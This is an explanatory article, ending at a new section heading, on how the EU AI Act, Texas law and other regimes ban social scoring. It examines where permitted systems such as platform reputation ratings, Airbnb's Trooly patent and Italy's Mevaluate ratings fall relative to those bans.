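# Bans on Social Scoring and the Permitted Systems That Do the Same Work

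## What the bans on social scoring prohibit

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics in a way that leads to worse treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that do this since 2 February 2025. The ban does not cover most scoring of people. Banks score borrowers, insurers score drivers, welfare offices score claimants and platforms score the people who work through them, often using the kind of data that a banned system would use. Someone with a bad score can be refused a loan or lose their livelihood. Lawmakers have found it hard to word a ban on social scoring that does not also forbid credit checks.

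A score of a person is a number, rank or label that sums up an assessment of that person or a prediction about them. Nathan Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) describes how a lender builds one. The lender gathers records of past borrowers, such as their credit history, type of job and marital status, and compares those who repaid with those who did not to find the combination of characteristics that best predicts repayment. It weights each characteristic by how closely it is associated with being a good or bad borrower. It then applies those weights to a new applicant's characteristics to produce a score, and picks a threshold for lending. If the threshold is a 90% estimated chance of repaying, an applicant at 91% gets the loan and one at 89% does not. The lender makes both estimates before either applicant has received any money, based on whether past borrowers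 repaid.

Scoring of this kind is much older than modern AI. Machine learning has mainly added variables, many of which now come directly from people's phones, computers and connected devices. EU law does not define a score. The closest term is profiling, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or movements.

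The idea of a separate ban on social scoring reached Western law through reports about China. In 2014 the Chinese government announced a Social Credit System, which Western journalists and politicians came to describe as a single state-run score for every citizen that decided what each of them could have. The actual system is patchier and concerns companies more than private individuals, but European lawmakers legislated with that description in mind. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed banning social scoring by public authorities in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, defended the ban by saying that China used social scoring "to control individuals". The final 2024 text mentions no country and also covers private companies.

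### The text of Article 5(1)(c)

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It prohibits selling, supplying or using such a system if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour or its gravity. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and added two prohibitions to Article 5. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the wording on social scoring did not change.

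The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines) give the fullest official reading of that wording. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them for the national bodies that enforce it. Under the Guidelines, the ban applies only if a system meets all three of its conditions.

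The EU ban applies only when someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. It therefore covers both providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. A town clerk who scores residents by hand from a paper file is outside the ban, even if the results are harsh.

The system must also evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Evaluation implies a judgement about a person, while classification can simply mean sorting people, for instance by age or height. The Commission interprets "social behaviour" very broadly, to include volunteering, paying debts, obeying traffic rules and how a person uses a service. Personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. The ban excludes one-off ratings from a single narrow context because the scoring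 must take place over a period of time, though the Commission warns against using this requirement as a loophole. In principle the ban does not cover the scoring of companies, unless a company's score aggregates scores of its staff and affects them directly.

The conditions so far exclude few scores. The Commission accepts that an ordinary credit score, such as one from the German agency SCHUFA, may count as an evaluation under the ban. Whether a score is forbidden therefore depends almost entirely on the remaining condition, which concerns how the score affects people.

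The score must lead to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment", although it is enough that a system on the market is capable of producing such treatment. Detrimental treatment requires some actual harm. Unfavourable treatment requires only that the person fares worse than others, for example by being selected for an extra inspection because of their score. Even a reward can qualify if it leaves those who miss it worse off. Because every score that decides anything leaves somebody worse off, the ban applies only if the treatment also fails at least one of two tests. It fails the context test if it occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the score's data came from. It fails the proportionality test if it is unjustified by, or disproportionate to, the behaviour scored. The Commission expects the provider and the deployer to show that their system passes both tests when it is inspected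 by a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act.

One example in the Guidelines meets all three conditions. A town uses an AI system to score how trustworthy its residents are, based on data about overdue library books, rubbish left on the street on the wrong day, late payment of local taxes and too little volunteering. Residents with low scores are blacklisted, lose public benefits and come under closer surveillance. The town is a deployer because it uses an AI system, and the system evaluates residents on their social behaviour over time. Losing benefits over a late library book is out of proportion, and the Commission lists the case under the proportionality test. The scheme would probably fail the context test too, since library lending records have no bearing on whether a household needs support.

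If the only consequence of returning books late were that the library stopped lending to that resident for a month, the ban would not apply, because the data and the treatment would belong to the same context and the response would fit the behaviour. Genicot's central claim about Article 5(1)(c) is that the same score can be lawful in one use and forbidden in another, and that no score is "social" by nature.

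A breach carries the highest fines in the Act. The amended penalty clause, reproduced in *Article 99* of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, sets the maximum at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. Each member state decides whether and how far its own public bodies can be fined, so the town with the blacklist might pay nothing.

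### The scoring that the Act permits under conditions

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Article 5 prohibits the top tier. High-risk systems, the second tier, are lawful as long as providers and deployers meet duties such as risk management, data quality control, transparency and human oversight. The third tier carries only disclosure duties, and the fourth carries none.

Much of the high-risk tier consists of scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists systems that evaluate job candidates, monitor and rate workers, or allocate tasks to them according to their behaviour. It also lists systems that grade students, decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, establish credit scores, or set prices for life and health insurance. Other entries cover tools that police use to assess the risk of someone offending and tools that border authorities use to assess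 the risk a traveller or migrant poses.

The high-risk list leaves out some scoring systems. The entry on credit scores makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The entry on insurance covers only life and health, so it imposes no high-risk duties for a system that prices car insurance, even one that tracks every journey the customer makes. Whether an entry applies also depends on what a system is "intended" for, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

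A system of a kind listed in Annex III can still be banned. The Guidelines give several examples, including one that assigns fraud scores to families who claim household allowances, based partly on the nationality of a claimant's spouse. Genicot concludes that the boundary between social scoring and high-risk scoring is far from clear. The Commission, however, suggests that a provider who meets the high-risk duties on data and oversight will be less likely to end up with a forbidden system.

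That reassurance means little for now, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply to credit or welfare scores that fall outside the ban. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Even after that date, a system already on the market will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply in any case, but only by 2 August 2030. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that scoring outside the ban is still subject to the GDPR's rules on profiling, automated decisions and the reuse of data for new purposes.

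### Four ways to define a ban, and what each leaves outside

A legislature that wants to forbid social scoring has to distinguish it from ordinary scoring. One way is by who does the scoring. An actor-defined ban, like the one the Commission proposed in 2021, applies only to certain scorers, such as public authorities. This kind of ban is fairly easy to apply, but it allows companies to do the same scoring it forbids ministries to do.

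A ban can instead be defined by the score's purpose, so that its reach depends on what the system is said or intended to do. The AI Act partly takes this approach in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 31* page, the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people "for a specific purpose in accordance with Union and national law". Almost any scorer can name a specific purpose, so much depends on whether the evaluation is lawful.

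A ban can also depend on where the data came from and where the consequences fall, as in the context test. A scorer cannot avoid this test by relabelling the system, but relatedness comes in degrees, and with enough data a statistician can usually find some connection between any two parts of a person's life. Finally, a ban can depend on the effect on the scored person, as in the proportionality test. This comes closest to what people object to in social scoring, but someone must decide how much worse treatment a given behaviour deserves, and there is no agreed scale for that. Article 5(1)(c) combines several of these approaches. It is no longer restricted to public authorities, it keeps a purpose exemption in the preamble, and a score can fall under the ban by failing either the context test or the proportionality test.

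A functional equivalent is a system that uses similar data and has similar effects on people as a banned one, but falls outside the wording of the ban. Whether a system counts as one therefore depends on the ban. For example, the 2021 proposal would not have covered a private company that rated people's trustworthiness from the same records as a ministry and shut them out of services as a result, so the company would have been a functional equivalent. Under the final text, it can be in breach. Calling a system a functional equivalent does not imply that it is unfair or should be illegal, since similar effects may be better justified in one setting than in another.

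Four kinds of permitted systems are close enough to social scoring to test where the bans stop applying. Platform reputation systems turn customers' ratings of drivers, hosts or sellers into a standing that affects how much business each gets. Telematics-based insurance prices car policies using driving data recorded by the car, a separate device or a phone app. Ratings of gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, can combine customers' marks with data on the worker's conduct, and the platform may use them to assign work or close accounts. Fraud risk scores rank benefit claimants or taxpayers by how likely they seem to be cheating, and officials use the ranking to choose whom to investigate.

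## Bans that depend on who does the scoring

A ban on scoring by public authorities applies to a public housing office but not to a private landlord, even if both run the same software on the same data and turn away the same tenants. Whoever drafts such a ban has to say which scorers it binds and decide what happens when one of them hires a company to do the scoring or buys scores that a company already sells.

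The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 banned social scoring only by public authorities or others acting on their behalf. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ban covered the sale or use of AI systems for scoring people's trustworthiness, if the scores led to disproportionate treatment or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. It applied to a company that an authority hired to do the scoring, but not to a bank that scored its customers for its own purposes, however harshly the bank treated them.

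### How the European ban came to cover companies

The first official objection came within two months, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion of June 2021, they pointed out that social media companies and cloud providers also hold vast amounts of personal data and can score people with it, and they called for the Act to prohibit social scoring of any type (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no logic in the limit either. They argued that private firms control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and that losing access to those can harm a person as gravely as losing a state service.

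The same idea reached the Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a first, partial compromise text dated 29 November that the Slovenian presidency drafted for the governments to discuss, extended the ban to private actors. It also added the sentence in the preamble that exempts lawful evaluation for specific purposes, and put insurance on the list of high-risk uses.

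These changes make most sense together. While the ban bound only public authorities, banks and insurers had little reason to worry about its wording. Once it bound everyone, a broad ban on evaluating people could have caught an ordinary credit check, and the new sentence in the preamble helped keep such checks outside the ban, as the limit to public authorities had done before. The Council formally endorsed the extension in November 2022, and the European Parliament in spring 2023. Genicot describes the extension as the only major amendment to the social scoring clause, which drew little debate compared with the rules on facial recognition in public places.

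The legislators also dropped the word "trustworthiness", so the final text covers evaluations of people in general. The European Commission now justifies the wider ban much as its critics had. It accepts that state scoring can have very significant consequences, because people depend on public services and have little power against the authorities that run them, but finds that companies' scores can do similar harm.

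Its examples include two practices that the extension brought under the ban. In one, a life insurer obtains a customer's spending records from a bank, and an AI system uses them to recommend a higher premium or a refusal, although they have no bearing on eligibility for cover. In the other, a private credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. The 2021 draft would have allowed both practices because neither scorer is a public authority or works for one.

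The final Act still exempts some scorers. It does not apply to AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, or to individuals who use AI in a purely personal capacity. The first exemption mostly benefits the state. An intelligence service that scored residents solely for national security would therefore fall outside the ban, but a welfare office that scored them the same way would not.

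### The Texas ban and its limits

Texas moved in the opposite direction. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the state's House of Representatives, introduced *H.B. No. 1709*, which would have placed heavy duties on private developers and users of high-risk AI. It also would have barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system to evaluate people on their behaviour or characteristics "with the intent to determine a social score" or some similar valuation of a person. The ban did not require that the score lead to bad treatment, or to any treatment, and read literally it could have covered credit scores.

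*Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) reported critics' warnings that the bill would stall American progress in AI. Capriglione filed a replacement in March 2025. According to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), it dropped many of the original's private-sector requirements and limited the ban on social scoring to government use. Biometric Update's *Texas charts independent path on AI regulation, awaits governor's okay* attributes the narrowing of the bill as a whole to months of negotiation and industry lobbying.

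The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Act, "a governmental entity may not use or deploy an artificial intelligence system" that rates or sorts people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" or a similar valuation, if this "results or may result in" any of three outcomes. Two closely follow the EU's context and proportionality tests. The third, infringement of any right under the federal or state constitution or under federal or state law, has no counterpart in Article 5(1)(c).

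Within government, the Texas wording is in some respects wider than the European one. It can cover a single assessment, because it does not require evaluation over a period of time. It also covers treatment that is out of proportion to a person's characteristics, whereas the EU's proportionality test refers only to behaviour. But Texas requires intent, which gives an agency a defence that a European authority does not have. Genicot argues that under Article 5(1)(c) only a score's practical consequences matter, not the intention behind it.

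The definition of a governmental entity includes the departments, boards, offices and other administrative units of the state and its political subdivisions if they exercise governmental functions, so it covers a city's welfare office. It excludes hospital districts and public universities, so a state university could score its students on their conduct in halls of residence and cut their financial aid based on the scores without breaching this section. The ban covers only use and deployment, so a company may build a social scoring system in Texas and sell it. The EU bans the sale as well.

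The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 also made its ban depend on who does the scoring. It barred public authorities from using a universal score to rank people for access to goods, services and public policies where this was illegitimate or disproportionate, but had no equivalent ban for companies.

### Whether China's system would meet the EU definition

Most scorers in China's social credit system are public bodies. Genicot describes the system as far from fully implemented. It consists mainly of blacklists and compliance records, along with local pilot schemes, and has no single national score for each citizen. The best-known blacklist, run by the Supreme People's Court, names people who were able to obey a court judgment, typically an order to pay a debt, but did not. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets.

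If an EU member state copied each of these elements, most of the compliance records would fall outside the EU ban, because they concern companies and the ban in principle protects only natural persons.

The court blacklist does concern individuals, and its consequences fall in a different area of life from the unpaid debt. A government would answer that the travel ban enforces the judgment and that the debtor can end it by paying. But it might not need this defence, because the Act's ban on social scoring applies only to AI systems. Under the Act, an AI system has to infer how to produce its output, and a program that checks a name against a list of court orders does not do this. The Council presidency's 2021 text had already proposed a narrower definition to exclude traditional software.

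A local pilot that the city of Changsha proposed comes closer. As Genicot describes it, residents gain points by giving blood, donating to the Chinese Red Cross or volunteering with the Communist Youth League, and lose them for traffic violations, criminal convictions or failing to pay their employees. This is an evaluation of social behaviour over time. Whether it would pass the context and proportionality tests depends on what the points are used for. Moving blood donors up the queue for public housing, for example, would be hard to defend.

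Again, adding and subtracting fixed numbers of points does not require AI. Genicot compares the idea to a points-based driving licence, which a driver can lose after enough traffic offences. The licence scheme differs in that its penalty affects only driving. If the city used AI to identify offenders on camera footage and deducted points automatically, the ban might apply, since the Commission requires only that the AI play a sufficiently important part in producing the score.

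The Commission's example of a nationwide scheme meets every condition of the ban. A government uses AI to monitor and rate its citizens on their social interactions, online activity, shopping habits and whether they pay bills on time. Those with low scores pay more for loans and have trouble travelling, renting a home or finding work. This closely resembles the Western description of the Chinese system, and the EU ban fits that description much better than it fits what China has built. Who does the scoring makes no difference here, because the courts and cities that run the Chinese schemes are public authorities and the 2021 draft would have bound them too. The obstacle to applying either version is that much of what they do needs no AI.

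### A public body that buys a commercial score

A ban defined by who does the scoring treats public and private scoring as separate activities, but an authority can buy a score that a company produced for other customers. Under the Commission's Guidelines, a score can lead to unfavourable treatment for the purposes of the EU ban even if one organisation produced it and another acts on it. The Guidelines give the example of a public authority that obtains a creditworthiness score from a specialist company, which drew on information about the person from a variety of sources. The Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores under the GDPR in its SCHUFA judgment.

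A town with limited money for emergency help with rent might rank applicants by a credit score it buys from an agency. The agency built the score for lenders, and basing loans on it may be lawful. Genicot would say that the score could become a social score when the town uses it, because a public service is then using it outside the context it was made for.

The result still depends on how broadly a court defines the context. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that, under a broad definition, credit card records and welfare support might belong to the same context because both involve flows of money. Even then, the town would have to justify refusing someone help with rent over a missed card payment, which is a sign of the financial trouble the help is meant to relieve.

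The final Act leaves the agency's position less certain. Provider and deployer each answer within their own responsibilities, but a credit agency may have thousands of customers and not know how each one uses its scores. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that vendors would blame their users for any bad outcome, and that users would reply that the score had not decided the matter. The Guidelines address the users' reply by stating that the score need not be the only cause of the treatment, but they do not explain how far a seller must check on its buyers.

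Under the 2021 draft, the same purchase would have raised a further problem. The town was a public authority, but the agency had produced the score on its own account, for banks, and it is hard to call that acting on the town's behalf. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described a public body that picks freelancers using a ranking LinkedIn offers to everyone. They asked whether LinkedIn would then be liable for supplying the ranking to the public sector, and the draft did not make this clear.

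It is unclear whether the Texas ban would cover the purchase. A county that receives a number from a credit bureau may not have used or deployed the bureau's AI system, which runs on the bureau's computers. It is also unclear whose intent counts. The bureau meant to estimate whether people would repay loans, and the county may say that it meant only to ration a small budget. But courts must interpret the Act broadly to protect people from reasonably foreseeable risks, and a county that sorts its residents by a purchased number is arguably assigning them a valuation of its own.

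The bureau itself is not liable on either reading, because it is not a governmental entity and a separate provision protects any defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. US consumer reporting law does, however, restrict the purposes for which the bureau may supply a report.

Texas left out the European draft's phrase about acting on an authority's behalf, so its ban may not cover outsourced scoring. If a county pays a contractor to run its rent scheme, and the contractor scores the applicants with its own software, the ban would bind neither of them unless a court found that the county was deploying the system through the contractor.

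### The case for binding only the state

The argument for limiting the ban to public authorities is based on the state's powers. The state can fine or imprison people and demand data from them by law. It can also take away their children, which no company can do. In one of the Commission's examples, a public agency scores families for risk to children and removes some children over such things as missed doctors' appointments and traffic fines. People also have only one tax office, whereas a customer turned away by one insurer can try another. On this view, competition and the laws on credit, insurance and discrimination should deal with private scoring, and a ban on it would mostly put useful services at risk.

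The point about leaving is the weaker half of this argument, because whether people can leave depends on the market and not on who owns the service. Under the Texas ban, the only broadband supplier in a rural district could rate its customers on their social media posts and disconnect those with the lowest ratings. The provisions of the Act that do bind private firms would protect these customers only if the supplier intended to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, such as a race or religion, and a disproportionate effect on that group does not prove intent. Under the EU ban, the supplier would have to show what the posts have to do with broadband. The Texas ban does cover a municipal swimming pool, because it is public, even though people can easily avoid it. If the inability to leave were the reason for the ban, it ought to cover the broadband supplier before the pool.

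Competition also helps less when competitors buy the same score. Genicot notes that landlords, employers and car insurers in countries such as the United States and Canada came to consult credit scores that a few agencies had produced for banks. If one landlord rejects a tenant over a low score, the tenant can expect the same from other landlords who buy it.

The point about coercion is stronger. It supports stricter rules for the state than for companies, and a legislature with time for only one ban could reasonably start with the state. But it doesn't justify letting companies do what the state may not, particularly when the state can buy the results.

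The most practical argument for the narrower ban is that the wider one needed a broad exemption. The EU exempted lawful evaluation with a specific purpose so that its ban could cover companies without forbidding ordinary business. The Commission lists credit scoring, insurance underwriting, fraud detection, employee evaluation and the scoring of users on online platforms among the practices that the ban does not rule out as such, provided they are lawful. The ban may therefore restrict companies only modestly, and public authorities can rely on the exemption too. The Texas ban has no such exemption, so a welfare office there cannot defend its scoring merely by naming a lawful specific purpose, though it can still argue that it never intended to produce a social score.

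## What counts as a score: platform reputation systems

Because the ban covers companies, it could apply to ratings on apps. A guest who books a flat online may have a star average from earlier hosts, a risk estimate that the platform keeps secret, and a report that the platform bought from an outside firm. Under Article 5(1)(c), only a system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time can count as social scoring, and a platform might argue that its ratings don't meet this condition.

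### Judgements, labels and time

The European Commission treats a ranking or a label as a score, just as it does a number. A platform therefore scores a customer whether it shows its staff a figure such as 0.83 or only the label "high risk".

The ban covers classification as well as evaluation, so a platform can come within it without evaluating anyone. A home-rental site that divides its customers into under-25s and everyone else has classified them, even if it draws no conclusion about either group. Calling a trust score a "customer segment" therefore does not take it outside the ban.

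The characteristics behind the score may be known, inferred or predicted. A date of birth on an account is known, "impulsive" might be inferred from the hours when someone books, and "likely to hold a party" is a prediction. The Commission says these differences can affect how accurate and fair the scoring is, particularly where nobody can easily check the data.

The Commission takes the words "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data must span a period, though they could also mean that the scorer has to keep evaluating the same person. Its example is an asylum authority that uses cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to judge whether particular migrants may abscond. The authority meets this part of the definition if the footage covers a period and the system evaluates individuals.

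On the Commission's reading, a platform also meets the requirement if it scores a new customer once, in under a second, from ten years of her public posts, but an AI tool that marks a single driving test does not. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the requirement in much the same way. The alternative reading would be easy to evade, since a scorer could calculate each score afresh and then delete it. But on the Commission's reading the phrase excludes little, because most commercial scores draw on a person's history.

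Platforms also rate businesses, which the ban does not protect as such. The Commission accepts that an organisation's score may affect people indirectly without triggering the ban. For example, a municipality's score may determine its budget and so affect everyone who lives there.

The line between scoring people and scoring companies is hard to apply on a marketplace, where a hotel chain and a woman letting her spare room may appear in the same list. If she transfers the listing to a company she owns, the platform can say that it now scores a company. But the Commission excludes company scores only where they do not depend on the behaviour or characteristics of individuals, and this score may still depend on how she answers messages and treats guests.

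### From a star average to a prediction

The Guidelines distinguish social scoring from users' ratings of the quality of a service, such as those for drivers and accommodation hosts. These ratings only add up scores given by people, which doesn't necessarily involve AI. The exclusion no longer applies if an AI system analyses the ratings together with other information to evaluate or classify people and the ban's other conditions are met.

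The Commission also distinguishes average ratings from AI-based social scoring by describing the latter as a probability and a forecast. But the town in the Commission's own example, which punishes residents for late library books, is reacting to past conduct and need not forecast anything. The absence of AI is a much better reason for the distinction, because the Act regulates only AI systems and an average is arithmetic.

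Suppose five hosts have given a guest 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3 stars. Her average is 4.4, which anyone can check by hand. The ban does not apply to this score, even though the score evaluates her behaviour over time and leaves her worse off if hosts turn away everyone below 4.5.

The platform then starts subtracting a tenth of a point for each late cancellation. She has cancelled late twice, so her score falls to 4.2. The score now combines ratings with other information, but a fixed rule like this still does not require AI.

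Next the platform trains a model on past bookings, some of which ended in damage or a disputed payment. The model uses the guest's ratings and cancellations, how often she has asked for refunds, the age of her account, and whether other accounts have logged in from her phone. It estimates a 6% chance that her next booking will end badly. No host gave her that score, and she cannot calculate it herself. It may be that high because she bought the phone second-hand from someone the platform had banned. Because this AI system evaluates her on data gathered over time, whether the social scoring ban applies now depends on how the platform treats her.

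The platform could go further and lower her score because she has travelled with low-scoring guests. That would be hard to defend under the proportionality test, which compares the treatment with the scored person's own behaviour.

The Guidelines leave at least one case open. A platform might use machine learning on the star ratings alone, for instance to identify hosts who mark harshly and correct for it. As worded, the exclusion stops applying only when a platform both uses AI and adds other information, and here the platform would add none. But the Act itself contains no exclusion for user ratings, so a court would probably consider only whether the model met the conditions of the ban.

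Passenger ratings also fit the exclusion imperfectly. Ride-hailing apps let drivers rate their passengers, and a passenger's average, like a driver's, combines marks given by people. But passengers provide no service to assess. Drivers are rating what a passenger is like to have in the car, which is closer to what people usually mean by social scoring. A plain passenger average is again outside the ban because it needs no AI.

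### The Airbnb patent

Trooly, a company founded in 2014, went well beyond ratings. It searched public records, search engines and social messaging services for signs that a person might cause trouble, and showed its customers the result on a digital scorecard. Fortune (2017) reported that Airbnb, a home-rental platform, was acquiring Trooly and had been its customer since 2015.

*Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* (Baveja, Sarma and Dalvi, 2015), Trooly's US patent, describes the method. The system starts with details such as a person's name, email address, phone number, date of birth and device identifier. It turns these into search queries and collects web pages, database records and posts. It then gives each document an identity score that reflects how well its details match the person. The system can also check whether the person has a fake social media profile.

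The system then looks in each document for words, images or links that appear in a dictionary for a trait, such as conscientiousness, neuroticism, narcissism or "badness". It combines the weight of each match with the identity score to rate the document, and combines the documents' ratings to measure the trait. The system also measures behaviour, including crime, sex work, involvement in civil litigation and writing online content "with negative language". A scoring system that uses both rules and machine learning converts all these measures into one trustworthiness score. If another person indicates that they trust the scored person, the system can adjust the score according to how trustworthy that other person is.

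A platform that ran this system in the EU would clearly meet the first element of the ban, because the system uses AI to evaluate individuals from posts and records that may go back years. But a company can own a patent without using the method. According to accomnews' *Neurotic, narcissistic?* (2020), when a newspaper asked Airbnb about the technology, the company linked it to work that followed the Trooly acquisition and declined to comment on its uses.

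The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, relied on the patent in a February 2020 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), summarised in EPIC's *In re Airbnb*. Airbnb's privacy policy disclosed that the company scored renters for risk before confirming reservations, and EPIC argued that it used the patented method to do so. EPIC called the practice unfair under the general US consumer protection statute because renters could not understand or challenge the assessments and Airbnb had not shown that they were accurate or unbiased.

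EPIC also argued that Airbnb was a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit files and background reports. That status would require the company to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and to show people their files. But the statute covers those who assemble information in order to supply reports to third parties, so Airbnb could reply that it supplied none if it used the scores only to decide whom to accept. Neither of EPIC's arguments depends on whether online posts have anything to do with renting a flat, which would be a central question in the EU.

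In August 2022 EPIC wrote to the FTC again, about an Airbnb system that blocks would-be renters it identifies as likely to throw a party, and objected that the company had not disclosed all the factors behind it (EPIC 2022). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists several press articles about unexplained Airbnb bans. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a ban followed from a complaint, a fixed rule or a prediction.

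### Safety checks and rewards that the Commission permits

The Commission accepts some trust scores. It permits online platforms to profile users for safety reasons if the data are relevant to the context and purpose of the assessment and the users' treatment is not disproportionate to their misbehaviour. It also permits companies to check customers for financial fraud, using transactions, history and other sources objectively relevant to the risk.

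A home-rental platform could therefore exclude a guest who had wrecked two flats. It could probably also consider a conviction for violence, because hosts may share their homes with strangers. It would have much more trouble explaining why a guest who once sued her employer, or who swears online, is likely to damage a host's property.

The example is less helpful for predictions. Someone whom a model blocks because she resembles past party-throwers may never have thrown a party, so there is no misbehaviour against which to judge whether the refusal is proportionate. Read strictly, the Commission's condition would rule out any such refusal, but the Commission cannot quite mean that, since it accepts credit scoring, which lenders also use to refuse people for things they have not done. A platform would presumably have to show that the prediction is reliable and the consequence modest, such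 as steering a guest who wanted a whole house towards a private room.

Rewards can fall under the ban, but the Commission permits a common scheme in which online shops use AI to score customers and offer privileges to those with a strong purchase history and few returns. These customers might get a faster returns process, or refunds without sending the goods back. The Commission considers this a proportionate reward for good behaviour, provided everyone else can still use the standard process.

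The example depends mostly on the proviso. If the shop used the same score to refuse returns from frequent returners, or to close their accounts, it could not rely on this example. It would have to justify the treatment, which it might be able to do for customers who send back worn clothes, for instance. The Guidelines do not deal with a shop that slows down its standard process until the "privilege" is what all its customers used to have.

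### Mevaluate, a reputation rating for anyone

The scores described so far help a platform run its own service. In Italy, a group of organisations called Mevaluate planned to sell reputation ratings as a product. Garante Privacy's *Piattaforma web per l'elaborazione di profili reputazionali* (2016), a decision of the Italian data protection authority, describes the plan, which the group first presented to the authority in June 2015. Members would upload documents about themselves, such as criminal record certificates, tax certificates, court rulings, diplomas and proof of volunteering. "Reputation consultants" would check that the documents were genuine, and an algorithm would calculate a rating. Other members could consult the rating when choosing suppliers, hiring staff or checking customers.

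*Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione* (Galli, 2023) describes the rating's five parts. The rating used letters from A to Z for criminal, tax and civil matters, and numbers from 0 to 100 for education and for work and civic engagement combined. The best possible rating was A-A-A-100-100 and the worst was Z-Z-Z-0-0.

People could have a profile without joining, because a member could create a "profile against third parties" about someone else, using court judgments for example. Members who were employers or clients would also put a clause in their contracts requiring workers or contractors to authorise the publication of documents about them, and anyone who refused would not get the contract. People who created profiles could earn royalties based on how often others viewed those profiles.

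The Garante banned the scheme on 24 November 2016, before it had started. It accepted that services of this kind could be legitimate, but found that a rating could seriously affect people's private lives and determine whether they obtained services or benefits. It also thought that reputation was too closely tied to dignity for a private body to measure it without a legal basis. Consent could not provide that basis where people gave it to counter a hostile profile or keep a job.

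The Garante also doubted the documents' value as evidence, since a medal for bravery does not guarantee that its holder is more credible than someone without one. Mevaluate had produced no proof that its algorithm worked, and people could not contest their scores. The Garante added that paying for profiles might encourage people to inform on each other, and that a login and password were poor protection for such an archive.

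In April 2018 the Tribunal of Rome lifted the ban except for profiles of people who had not joined. It held that private parties were free to organise rating services for people who consented, and that the quality of the ratings could be left to the market.

Italy's highest court for civil cases, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), set that judgment aside. It held that the market's opinion was irrelevant because the question was whether members had validly consented. Joining a platform did not count as accepting an algorithm if members could not find out how it worked and which factors it considered. The court called this the algorithm's *schema esecutivo*, roughly its working scheme, and sent the case back to Rome.

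The Tribunal ruled against Mevaluate in June 2022. The association had told members which facts counted more than others, but not how the system turned those facts into a rating. Mevaluate appealed in turn, and in October 2023 the Cassazione ruled in its favour. Galli reports that the court required a detailed and unambiguous description of the procedure, but not of its mathematics, and that members did not have to be able to predict their own rating. The decision ended the ban on rating members.

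Galli argues that Mevaluate should have lost under this definition. Its rules counted older facts for less without specifying whether age was measured in days, months or years, and weighted unpaid civil debts by "gravity" without defining it. He uses invented figures to show why this matters. If crimes against the person had a value of 10 and a weight of 5, and crimes against public morality a value of 5 and a weight of 10, both would come to 50, so an aggravated assault could do no more damage to a rating than an act of public indecency. The court also left undecided whether the contract clauses had undermined consent, which had been one of the Garante's most serious objections.

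The litigation applied Italian law from before the GDPR. Someone with such a rating could now rely on a later Court of Justice judgment, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Future of Privacy Forum discusses. The judgment entitles people subject to automated decisions to meaningful information about the procedures and principles that produced their score.

Mevaluate's rating is closer to the popular picture of a social credit score than anything on Airbnb. It combines criminal records, tax debts and volunteering into a judgment of the whole person, for use in almost any dealing. Yet the AI Act's ban may not cover it. Galli found that the 2021 draft did not apply because Mevaluate was not a public authority. The final text also covers private companies, but his other objection still stands. The system follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance rather than learning from data, and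 he thinks it an exaggeration to call that AI. If Mevaluate replaced its fixed weights with ones that a model had learned from past disputes, the ban could apply even if the documents and uses stayed the same. Members' consent would not then exempt it, because Article 5(1)(c) makes no exception for people who agree to be scored.

### When a score moves between platforms

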